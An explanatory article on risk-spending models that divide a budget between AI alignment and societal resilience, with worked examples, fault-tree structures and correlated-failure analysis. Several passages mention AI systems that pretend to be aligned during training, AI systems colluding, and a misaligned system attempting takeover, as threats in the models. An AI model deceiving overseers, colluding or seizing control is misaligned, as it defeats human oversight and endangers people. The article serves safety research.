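# Additive, multiplicative, weakest-link and constant-elasticity models of AI risk spending: when they recommend splitting money between alignment and resilience

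## What do these models decide, and what goes into one?

An AI risk-spending model is a mathematical way to divide a fixed sum between different ways of preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The simplest version has two options, alignment and resilience. Alignment spending pays for work on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Resilience spending, which some writers call societal hardening, pays for making society harder to harm or overpower, for example through cyber defence, biodefence and emergency response. The best allocation may give everything to one option, which economists call a corner solution, or fund both, which they call an interior solution.

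Informal advice tends to favour funding both. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that technical alignment should "complement, rather than substitute for" political, institutional and societal measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes resilience as a further layer of protection in case technical safeguards fail. Such advice is hard to dispute, but it gives little help in setting a budget because it is compatible with both a 50:50 split and a 95:5 one. A model does produce a specific split, but the modeller must first settle several questions that the informal advice leaves open.

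Both kinds of spending already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, an international fund, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment research projects in its first round, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. For resilience, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory with up to £300 million in funding to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The laboratory would be as useful against a natural epidemic as against one that an AI system helped to cause. The UK's 2026 Budget targets misbehaving AI more directly. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, it set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

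Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The length matters because defences take time to build and because a system far more capable than its opponents may get past their defences. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a comparable period, from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. It lasts 18 months, which is between fast and slow.

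### The parts of a model

A model first needs a defined outcome, usually the probability of one very bad event. Gan uses a permanent loss of human control over AI, while the economist Charles Jones uses human extinction. The choice of event affects how much resilience is worth in the model. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover from it, or adapt society to the next one. A stockpile of antibiotics, for example, helps with recovery. It may save many lives without changing the probability that an attack happens, but in a model with a yes-or-no outcome, the stockpile counts only if it keeps the disaster below the chosen threshold.

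The models also assume a fixed budget, so if *a* is alignment spending and *r* is resilience spending, *a* + *r* is constant and each extra pound for one comes out of the other. In practice, some funding can't be moved between the two. According to the Cabinet Office, public funds account for £100 million of the biosecurity laboratory's backing, and the rest consists of commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support. A funder can't turn those credits into a grant for an alignment researcher. The constraint therefore fits a funder who is still deciding how to divide its money better than it fits a country's existing programmes.

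A model then needs two response curves, each showing how one probability of failure falls as spending on it rises. Write *p*(*a*) for the probability that alignment fails and *q*(*r*) for the probability that society's defences fail. Where the defences act as a backup, *q* is conditional on alignment having already failed. People sometimes call a system misaligned because it did harm. Großmann objects that this makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure instead of a property anyone can test. In a spending model, if "alignment failed" just means "catastrophe followed", then *p* is already the whole risk and *q* adds nothing. So alignment failure has to be defined by what the system pursues or how it behaves, judged against a standard fixed beforehand, whether or not harm follows.

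Any formula for *q*(*r*) is mostly an assumption for now, because there is little evidence about the height and slope of the curves. Bengio and colleagues find hardly any concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. They also note that some measures, such as incident response in cybersecurity, are much more mature than others.

The last part is the rule that combines *p* and *q* into the outcome. A modeller can add the two effects, multiply the failure probabilities, let the weaker protection determine the outcome, or use constant elasticity of substitution, a wider family of formulas that includes the other three as special or limiting cases. Choosing a rule means making an assumption about the world, above all about whether survival requires both protections to hold (a series structure) or only one (a parallel structure).

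### A total without a split

No published model seems to divide a budget between exactly alignment and resilience. Gan's model is similar in form: a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the later danger. But the laboratory has no option to spend computing power on strengthening the society outside it.

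The best-known economic treatment has no division at all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a representative person who divides income between consumption and a single sum *x* for reducing the risk of extinction. The risk comes due once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and it depends on *x* in this way, with population set to one:

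δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In his baseline, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, so half a percentage point of risk remains however much is spent. He sets α so that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to his August 2025 slides.

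Optimal spending is still large because policymakers place a high value on lives. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per head of roughly $85,000. Jones calculates a quick lower bound on the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption by multiplying three numbers: the elasticity of risk with respect to spending (the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending), which he takes to be at least 0.01; the risk itself, 1%; and the value of remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The product is 1.8%. When he solves the full model at its baseline values, the optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year.

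His headline claim, in the published chapter's abstract, is more cautious. It is that spending "at least 1 percent of GDP annually" can be justified in most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered, without placing any value on future generations. "Most" is based on ten million simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges that Jones chose. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, reaching at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell between zero and 1%, so the optimum was nearly always either zero or large. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and don't estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The range for the effectiveness of spending runs from no effect to removing 99% of the removable risk with one year's GDP, which reflects how little is known about it.

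How effective *x* is depends on how it is divided between *a* and *r*, which the model does not specify. δ(*x*) could be the lowest risk obtainable from *x* under the best division, or it could equally be the risk under some customary and rather poor division, and the formula would look the same. Jones calculates that if mitigation were five times less effective than in his baseline, the optimal amount would fall to zero. A planner who takes the total from one model and leaves the split for later has therefore already assumed something about the split. Jones does not claim otherwise, and he ends his slides by asking which mitigation strategies are effective, with slowing down to invest in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI as candidates.

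The split is also hard to see in actual budgets. Professional Security reports that the UK's 2026 Budget gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million. The institute supports the Alignment Project and has also awarded seed grants (up to £4 million in total, according to Bengio and colleagues) for protecting societal systems. The £120 million figure does not show how much of the new money is *a* and how much is *r*. A programme's label may not show the split either. In an update on its foundation, OpenAI puts biosecurity and "AI model safety" under one Head of AI Resilience, but AI model safety includes foundational research on avoiding safety issues in the models themselves, much of which would count as alignment spending here.

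### The shared example

To compare the combining rules fairly, we hold everything else fixed, using the following numbers. They are illustrations, not estimates, and we call them "our example" whenever we use them again.

The budget is 10 units, so *a* + *r* = 10. A unit may be a million pounds or ten billion dollars. With no spending, alignment fails with probability 0.2 and society's defences fail with probability 0.5. Putting the whole budget into either one halves its probability of failure, to 0.1 for alignment or 0.25 for the defences. How each probability changes between no spending and the full budget is a separate assumption, and three curves cover the main possibilities.

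| Our example | Straight-line | Constant-percentage | Diminishing-percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*a*) | 0.2 − 0.01*a* | 0.2 · 2^(−*a*/10) | 0.2/(1 + *a*/10) |
| *q*(*r*) | 0.5 − 0.025*r* | 0.5 · 2^(−*r*/10) | 0.5/(1 + *r*/10) |
| *p* after 0, 5 and 10 units | 0.200, 0.150, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.141, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.133, 0.100 |
| *q* after 0, 5 and 10 units | 0.500, 0.375, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.354, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.250 |
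| Cut in the remaining probability from the first unit | 5.0% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Cut in the remaining probability from the tenth unit | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

On the straight line, each unit of alignment spending removes one percentage point from *p*, which is a growing share of what remains as *p* shrinks. On the constant-percentage curve, each unit removes 6.7% of the remaining probability. Jones's formula has the same shape, but he applies it only to the removable part of the risk. On the diminishing-percentage curve, the easy gains come first, and later units remove a smaller share of what is left.

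Whether a curve has diminishing returns depends on how the returns are measured. In percentage points, both the constant-percentage and diminishing-percentage curves do. On the constant-percentage curve, for example, the first unit of alignment spending takes 1.3 points off *p* and the tenth only 0.7. In proportional terms, only the diminishing-percentage curve has diminishing returns. The proportional rate at which *p* falls per extra unit is 1/(20 − *a*) on the straight line, (ln 2)/10 on the constant-percentage curve and 1/(10 + *a*) on the diminishing-percentage curve. The rates for *q* are the same with *r* in place of *a*.

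In the example, a unit of alignment reduces *p* by the same proportion as a unit of resilience reduces *q*, but by fewer points. On the straight line, a unit of alignment takes one point off *p*, while a unit of resilience takes 2.5 points off *q*. Whether that is a reason to prefer resilience depends entirely on the combining rule.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists give precise meanings to "complements" and "substitutes", terms that Großmann uses loosely. Let *F*(*a*, *r*) be a measure of success, where higher is better. The two inputs are complements on that measure if more of one raises the marginal value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. The cross-partial derivative ∂²*F*/∂*a*∂*r* is therefore positive for complements, negative for substitutes, and zero if the inputs do not interact.

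Suppose catastrophe requires both protections to fail, so that risk is *p*(*a*)*q*(*r*). The probability of survival is 1 − *p*(*a*)*q*(*r*), and its cross-partial is −*p*′(*a*)*q*′(*r*). Spending lowers each probability of failure, so both slopes are negative and the cross-partial is negative too. Alignment and resilience are therefore substitutes when the outcome is the probability of survival. The logarithm of risk is ln *p*(*a*) + ln *q*(*r*). Neither term contains both inputs, so the cross-partial is zero and the inputs don't interact on this scale, even though the events, spending and probabilities are the same.

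Our example shows this if we let the planner halve both probabilities. Risk starts at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Halving *p* lowers it to 0.05, which raises the probability of survival by 5 points. If resilience spending has already halved *q*, the same alignment work lowers risk from 0.05 to 0.025, a gain of only 2.5 points. Resilience has made alignment less valuable in points but not in proportion, since alignment work halves the risk both times. The effect reverses if we use the reciprocal of risk, the average number of such episodes per catastrophe. Halving *p* raises that number from 10 to 20 without resilience spending and from 20 to 40 with it, so by this measure the two are complements.

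The possible allocations rank in the same order on all three scales, because anything that lowers the risk also raises survival, lowers the logarithm of the risk and raises its reciprocal. If the response curves are known, the best division of the budget is therefore the same on every scale, and a planner cannot decide whether to split from the sign of the interaction alone. Bengio and colleagues call resilience a complement to technical safeguards and also a layer of "defence-in-depth", which their glossary explains as independent safeguards that remain in place when another fails. Two such layers are substitutes in survival probability. The two descriptions are consistent, because "complement" in ordinary English means only that having one is no reason to do without the other, but that meaning does not support any particular split.

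## What chain of events does each form assume?

Each combining rule is a claim about which failures must occur before a catastrophe does. Safety engineers draw such claims as diagrams, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main kinds. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the listed failures is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. An event tree starts from the first mishap and works forwards, with a probability at each branch for what happens next. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both.

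The diagrams are small because there are only two protections. *p* has the same meaning as before, but for now let *q* be the overall probability that society's defences would fail, whether or not alignment holds. Let *j* be the probability that both alignment and society's defences fail.

If either failure is enough to cause catastrophe, the structure is series and the risk is *p* + *q* − *j*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the two failures and *j* is the probability that both occur. Subtracting *j* avoids counting the double failure twice. If catastrophe requires both failures, the structure is parallel and the risk is *j*.

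If the two failures never coincide, the probability of both, *j*, is zero and the series risk is *p* + *q*. If they are independent, *j* is *pq* and the series risk is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so the probability of survival is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). At the other extreme, the rarer failure happens only when the more common one does, so *j* is the smaller of *p* and *q*, and the series risk is the larger.

Full overlap arises whenever one factor determines both failures. Suppose each protection holds up to some level of AI capability and fails beyond it. In our example, alignment would fail in the 20% of cases with the most capable AI, and the defences would fail in the top 50%. If either failure is enough to cause catastrophe, it happens in the top 50% of cases, so the weaker protection determines the outcome. If both failures are necessary, catastrophe happens only in the top 20%, so the stronger protection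 determines the outcome.

| What catastrophe requires | How the failures overlap | Probability of catastrophe | Form | Our example (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either failure (series) | Never together | *p* + *q* | Additive | 0.70 |
| Either failure (series) | Independent | 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | Multiplicative in survival | 0.60 |
| Either failure (series) | Full overlap | The larger of *p* and *q* | Weakest-link | 0.50 |
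| Both failures (parallel) | Independent | *pq* | Multiplicative in failure | 0.10 |
| Both failures (parallel) | Full overlap | The smaller of *p* and *q* | Best-shot | 0.20 |

The table has no row for a parallel structure whose failures never coincide, because its risk is zero. It also has no row for intermediate members of the constant-elasticity family, because economists define them by how easily one input can replace the other rather than by which events must occur.

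If we know nothing about the overlap, the series risk in our example could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, and the parallel risk anywhere from zero to 0.20. The gap between these ranges is 0.30, while each range is only 0.20 wide, so a planner who assumes the wrong structure here will be further from the true risk than one who knows the structure but not the overlap.

The word "multiplicative" covers two different rows. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses the series version. A decision-maker divides a budget among several independent threats, any one of which would end humanity, so the objective is the product of the survival probabilities. In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance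 of survival is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

In this version, each improvement is worth more when the other survival probability is high, so alignment and resilience are complements in survival probability, whereas in the parallel version they are substitutes. Calling a model multiplicative doesn't specify which of these applies.

The additive row is the hardest to satisfy exactly. It can fail even for extinction, which can happen only once. Suppose a misaligned system threatens humanity first, and a second danger, which only the defences can stop, comes later if anyone is left. In our example, the first causes extinction with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 0.6, but the 0.4 depends on the 0.8 chance of surviving the first danger.

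Halving *p* to 0.1 lets humanity survive more often to face the second danger, whose contribution rises to 0.45, so the total falls by 5 percentage points. The additive form leaves out that rise and gives a fall of 10. It is a good approximation when both probabilities are small. At 0.02 and 0.05, the sum is 0.070 and the exact figure for independent failures is 0.069.

### Which threats fit which structure

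A takeover attempt that society might repel is parallel, because catastrophe requires both alignment and resilience to fail. First, developers build a system that pursues something they did not intend, and it tries to seize control. Cyber defenders, emergency services and governments then either stop it or fail to. This second stage occurs only if alignment has already failed.

The series structure fits a case where misalignment exists alongside a separate catastrophe that only resilience can block, and misuse is the obvious candidate for the second danger. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misuse from misalignment because a system may work as intended and still serve a harmful human purpose. If attackers use such a system to help release a pathogen, better alignment with the developer's intentions may do nothing to stop them. But Sienicki and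 Sienicki do not treat the pathways as mutually exclusive or independent. Misuse can involve autonomous systems, and competition between developers can weaken the safeguards against several dangers at once. These overlaps are a reason not to take the additive row literally.

A pure series model also assumes that the defences are useless against the misaligned system itself. If they have some chance of stopping it, that part of the tree is parallel, and the whole is a mixture. Let *s* be the probability of the separate catastrophe and assume that it is independent of the takeover attempt. The risk is then

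1 − (1 − *pq*)(1 − *s*)

With *p* and *q* as in our example and *s* at 0.05, the risk is 0.145. Halving either *p* or *q* alone lowers it to about 0.098. If the resilience work that halves *q* also halves *s*, the risk falls to about 0.074. Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory would lower both *q* and *s*. A model that covers only takeover leaves out the reduction in *s*.

Sometimes the modeller doesn't know which gate to draw. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to trace how an AI far beyond human ability might cause disaster. It labels some gates "AND/OR?" because it is unclear which combination of measures would make the system's goals safe. This uncertainty arises within alignment, before considering what society's defences can add.

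### Three layers, and what halving one of them does

The parallel structure extends to more than two protections. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing recovery. The probability of extinction from a given threat is

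*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃

where *P*₁ is the probability that the threat gets past prevention, *P*₂ the probability that it then gets past response, and *P*₃ the probability that it then gets past resilience. The second and third are conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves their product if the other two stay the same. Equal cuts in percentage points do not have equal effects. Taking 0.1 off *P*₁ lowers the product by 0.1 × *P*₂ × *P*₃, which is very little if the later layers are strong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times.

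They note that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. For example, if a large asteroid strikes, the damage will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do at the response stage. If so, money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food for afterwards.

Our term "resilience spending" covers both the second and third layers in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model, so for extinction *q* corresponds to *P*₂ × *P*₃. How far money can lower *q* depends on the threat. They class an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, which grows through many moderate steps and so gives people repeated chances to respond. They class an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering as both a leverage risk, which grows in a few large steps, and an agency risk, in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone and may anticipate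 the survivors' plans. Against such an agent, the second and third layers could each have a failure probability near 100%. The product rule would still be correct, but halving *q* might cost far more than halving *p*.

Assuming that the other layers stay the same is a strong assumption. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have not considered interactions between layers, and they give an example of one that could help or harm. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, which would weaken resilience, but they might also happen to hinder a malicious group.

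Sienicki and Sienicki divide the event tree at a different point. They separate the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the probability of avoiding every permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. The losses they consider are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. If *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, this part of the risk is

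P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't assume independence. A second term covers permanent losses that occur without any such catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. A model with only the product sets this second term to zero.

Resilience spending can affect both factors. Cyber defence that contains an attack early lowers the probability of catastrophe, as alignment does, while food stores and plans for rebuilding raise *Q*. A planner therefore can't simply equate the first factor with alignment (*a*) and the second with resilience (*r*).

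Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an intervention may change which catastrophes remain possible. If it prevents mainly the recoverable ones, the chance of recovery from those that still occur goes down even though total risk has fallen. Better alignment can likewise raise *q*, the chance that the defences fail to stop an alignment failure. Suppose that the 0.2 chance of alignment failure in our example is split equally between crude and subtle failures. The defences stop four in five of the crude failures but only one in five of the subtle ones. On average they fail half the time, so *q* is 0.5 and the risk is 0.10.

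Alignment work that eliminates every crude failure halves *p* to 0.1. The remaining failures are all subtle, so *q* rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 0.08, a reduction of a fifth instead of a half. This pattern seems likely because developers will find it easier to fix the failures that are easy to notice, and those may also be the ones that society could have caught. A model in which *q*(*r*) doesn't depend on *a* excludes this effect.

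### When the protections fail together

If the overall probabilities of two failures are known, one more number gives the probability of both. Let *c* be the correlation between them, which is positive if they tend to happen together. Then

*j* = *pq* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, uses this relation for AI systems that work in stages, but it holds for any two events. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the square root is 0.2, so *j* = 0.10 + 0.2*c*. A correlation of 0.3 raises the parallel risk from 0.10 to 0.16. The correlation cannot exceed 0.5 here, because *j* is then 0.2 and every alignment failure coincides with a failure of the defences.

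The two failures can be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose half of all possible futures are hard, perhaps because AI is unusually capable, and half are easy. In a hard future, alignment fails with probability 0.4 and the defences fail with probability 0.8. In an easy future, alignment never fails and the defences fail with probability 0.2. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, and the two failures are independent within each kind of future. Yet the probability that both fail is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as with a correlation of 0.3.

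Correlation has the opposite effect in a series structure. The same correlation of 0.3 lowers the series risk from 0.60 to 0.54, because when failures coincide, fewer occasions have any failure at all. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems made of several AI components, finds the same asymmetry. When components tend to fail together, assuming independence understates the reliability of a series and overstates that of a redundant design. In the paper's example of a system that needs two of three components to succeed, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.338, while the dependence it measured gives about 0.37.

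If failures are positively correlated, a parallel model that assumes independence understates the risk by a larger factor as the protections get better. Suppose that each of two protections fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the risk that both fail is one in ten thousand, but a correlation of 0.3 makes it about 31 times as large. The same correlation lowers the risk in a series model by only about 15%. A claim that risk is very low because several good protections would all have to fail therefore depends heavily on independence.

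Much of this trouble comes from using the wrong *q*. The probability of a double failure always equals *p* times the probability that the defences fail given that alignment has failed. If *q* is that conditional probability, the product *pq* needs no correction for correlation. In the futures just described, the conditional probability is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, while the overall probability that the defences fail is 0.5. A planner who estimated *q* from how society copes with ordinary hackers and natural epidemics might get about 0.5, and so report a risk of about 0.10 when the true risk was 0.16. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of simpler cybersecurity models, which often treat variables as independent and so leave out how later steps depend on earlier ones.

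The opposite mistake is to correct for correlation twice. If *q* is already a conditional probability of 0.8 and the planner also applies a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a risk of 0.208. That is impossible, because it is higher than the probability of an alignment failure, and the event can't happen without one. In our example, *q* is conditional whenever the defences are a backup, so the parallel risk with no spending is exactly 0.10.

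Nobody has measured the correlation between alignment failures and failures of society's defences, but evidence from software suggests it would be unwise to assume it is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

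Li tested language models that first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. Across six models and two datasets, the errors at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30, though on one of the tasks it was close to zero. Li attributes the correlation to some inputs being hard at both stages, rather than to the same model handling both. A highly capable misaligned system could be a hard input for both its developers and everyone else, but an average from intrusion detection doesn't establish the value of *c* for society as a whole.

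### Shared failures within alignment

The closest AI safety study to this question covers only alignment techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different techniques would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

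Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions are:

- developers who won't accept the cost or lost performance that safety requires
- extreme or sudden growth in AI capability
- systems that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task produces bad behaviour much more widely
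- tasks for which checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- systems that generalise dangerously from their alignment training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, all fit easily into current practice. They also have nearly the same weaknesses, since five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Using them together therefore gives much less protection than you would expect from three techniques.

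Other pairs share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. The paper rates representation engineering as vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion or emergent misalignment, where debate is weak. At least one of the two should still work under each of the seven conditions except dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique but Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

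Dung and Mai conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and then train a stronger one on the results. Both methods would probably reduce performance considerably. The rating for amplification is also less reliable than it looks, because Dung and Mai mark it as free of deception and collusion in their summary table but write in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to both.

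The authors call the analysis highly exploratory. They judged whether each condition applies but did not assign probabilities. Two techniques could share five weaknesses that hardly ever occur, or only one that occurs all the time, so the number of shared weaknesses doesn't give a correlation.

All seven techniques are also ways of training or designing an AI system. The paper excludes monitoring and governance controls and does not cover society's defences. Its findings concern layers within alignment, so in our terms they bear on how fast *p*(*a*) falls as a funder adds techniques. They do not measure the link between *p* and *q*.

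One of the seven conditions, a sudden jump in capability, could plausibly make alignment and resilience fail together. It might defeat several alignment techniques and also leave cyber defenders and public authorities too little time to adapt. Both protections could fail too if people relied on misaligned AI to build the defences.

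## When does an additive model put all the money in one place?

In the additive model, the risk is *p*(*a*) + *q*(*r*), with no connection between the two failures. If returns are also linear, it is best to spend everything on one option. In our example, each unit of resilience removes 2.5 percentage points of risk and each unit of alignment removes only 1, so resilience is always the better choice. Putting all ten units into resilience lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.45, compared with 0.525 for an even split and 0.60 for spending everything on alignment.

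The result depends on both assumptions, that returns are constant and that the causes don't interact. *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* (2015), a blog post by Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, describes a combat game in which returns are constant but the purchases interact. A player has $100 to spend on $1 swords, which each add 5 damage per second, and $1 shields, which each add 20 health. A fighter's strength is damage multiplied by health, so a player who buys only swords has a strength of zero, and the best purchase is 50 of each. *Concave and convex altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that if two causes have identical diminishing returns, a funder does best to give them equal amounts, even if they don't interact.

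Resilience gets the whole budget in our example because its probability of failure starts higher, so halving it removes more risk. With straight lines, the recommendation is very sensitive to the starting estimates. If alignment's probability of failure started at 0.49, the whole budget would still go to resilience, but at 0.51 it would all go to alignment. With the diminishing-percentage curves, the same change raises alignment's share only from 4.9 units to 5.1. Even with straight lines, a planner who funded the wrong one would lose little near the point where the recommendation switches, because the two options are almost equally good there.

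### The rule of equal marginal returns

Suppose a planner considers moving a small sum from resilience to alignment. Each pound moved lowers *p* by −*p*′(*a*) and raises *q* by −*q*′(*r*), so the transfer helps if the first number is larger. At a best split that funds both options, no small transfer in either direction can help. The two marginal returns must therefore be equal:

−*p*′(*a*) = −*q*′(*r*)

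If the best allocation gives everything to resilience, the first pound spent on alignment would remove no more risk than the last pound spent on resilience. As long as neither option has increasing returns, measured in percentage points of risk removed, the planner can compare these two pounds to tell whether to fund only resilience.

| Our example, with risk *p* + *q* | Straight-line | Constant-percentage | Diminishing-percentage |
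|---|---|---|---|
| Return on alignment at *a* = 0 (points per unit) | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Return on resilience at *r* = 10 (points per unit) | 2.50 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Best split, alignment to resilience | 0 : 10 | 0 : 10 | 1.6 : 8.4 |
| Risk at the best split | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.444 |
| Risk at an even split | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.467 |

The constant-percentage column shows that diminishing returns do not guarantee a split. Each unit removes the same percentage of the remaining probability, so it reduces risk more when spent on the larger one. Spending ten units on resilience lowers *q* to 0.25, which is still above the 0.2 for alignment. Alignment would receive money only if the budget exceeded 13.2 units.

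On the diminishing-percentage curves, the marginal returns are 2/(10 + *a*)² for alignment and 5/(10 + *r*)² for resilience. Setting them equal gives

10 + *r* = √2.5 × (10 + *a*)

Together with *a* + *r* = 10, this puts about 1.6 units into alignment and 8.4 into resilience. Both returns are then 1.48 points per unit, and the risk is about 0.444. The split also depends on the size of the budget. The first 5.8 units should all go to resilience, and alignment gets a share only after that. A planner with 5 units would therefore spend them all on resilience, while one with 100 units on the same curves would give alignment 36% of the money.

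In this case, the best split lowers the risk by only 0.6 points compared with funding resilience alone. An even split leaves the risk 2.3 points higher than the best split does.

Equal marginal returns can also mark the worst split instead of the best. This happens if returns increase, as they might for a vaccine factory that is no use until it is finished. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum post, argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people usually assume. To see the problem, keep the same starting probabilities and let the full budget still halve either one, but make the reduction grow with the square of spending:

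*p* = 0.2 − 0.001*a*² and *q* = 0.5 − 0.0025*r*²

The marginal returns are equal at 7.1 units of alignment and 2.9 of resilience, but the risk there is 0.629, higher than at any other allocation. The best allocation is again all resilience, where the risk is 0.45.

### A small gift in a large field

So far the planner has controlled the whole budget. Most donors add a little to what others already spend. Let *m*ₐ and *m*ᵣ be the current marginal returns on alignment and resilience, and suppose a donor gives a small sum *g*, with a share *s* going to alignment. The reduction in risk is approximately

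*g* × [*s* × *m*ₐ + (1 − *s*) × *m*ᵣ]

This is a straight line in *s*, so unless the two returns are equal, the donor should give everything to the option with the higher return. The formula leaves out diminishing returns and any interaction between the two options, but those effects shrink roughly with the square of the gift. A small donor is therefore close to the additive case under any smooth model, including the multiplicative ones. The argument can fail only where a model has a kink, as the weakest-link form does when the two protections are equally weak.

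A small donor may do best to give everything to one option even when the field as a whole should split its money. Suppose the field spends 5 units each on alignment and resilience, in the additive model with diminishing-percentage curves. Extra spending then removes 2.22 points of risk per unit on resilience and 0.89 on alignment, so a donor with 0.01 units should give it all to resilience. That gift lowers the return on resilience only from 2.222 to 2.219, so the next donor faces almost the same choice. If the field instead spends 1 unit on alignment and 9 on resilience, the returns are 1.65 for alignment and 1.39 for resilience, and the same donor should give everything to alignment. In both cases, the best split of the field's ten units is 1.6 for alignment and 8.4 for resilience.

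The economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that a rational altruist will give to only one charity, because an individual's donations won't turn the most important cause in the world into the second most important (summarised in Econlib, 2008). The exception is someone both very rich and very generous. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, similarly finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions rather than typical individuals. *Philanthropic diversification*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, adds that an ordinary gift can also run into diminishing returns if the charity is very small.

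How much a donor can give to one area before splitting the gift depends on how far the field is from its best allocation. In our example, if the field spends 5 units each on alignment and resilience, a newcomer could give 8.7 units to resilience, nearly doubling the field's spending, before alignment became equally attractive. If the field spends 1 unit on alignment and 9 on resilience, a gift of about 1 unit to alignment would equalise the returns.

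Some funders of resilience are now large enough to affect the return on other donors' money. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the United States and later elsewhere. The US$1 billion is more than twenty times the first round of the Alignment Project, which is only one of several funders of alignment research. A donor choosing between the two fields should estimate the return on cyber defence after OpenAI's money arrives, which may be well below the earlier return.

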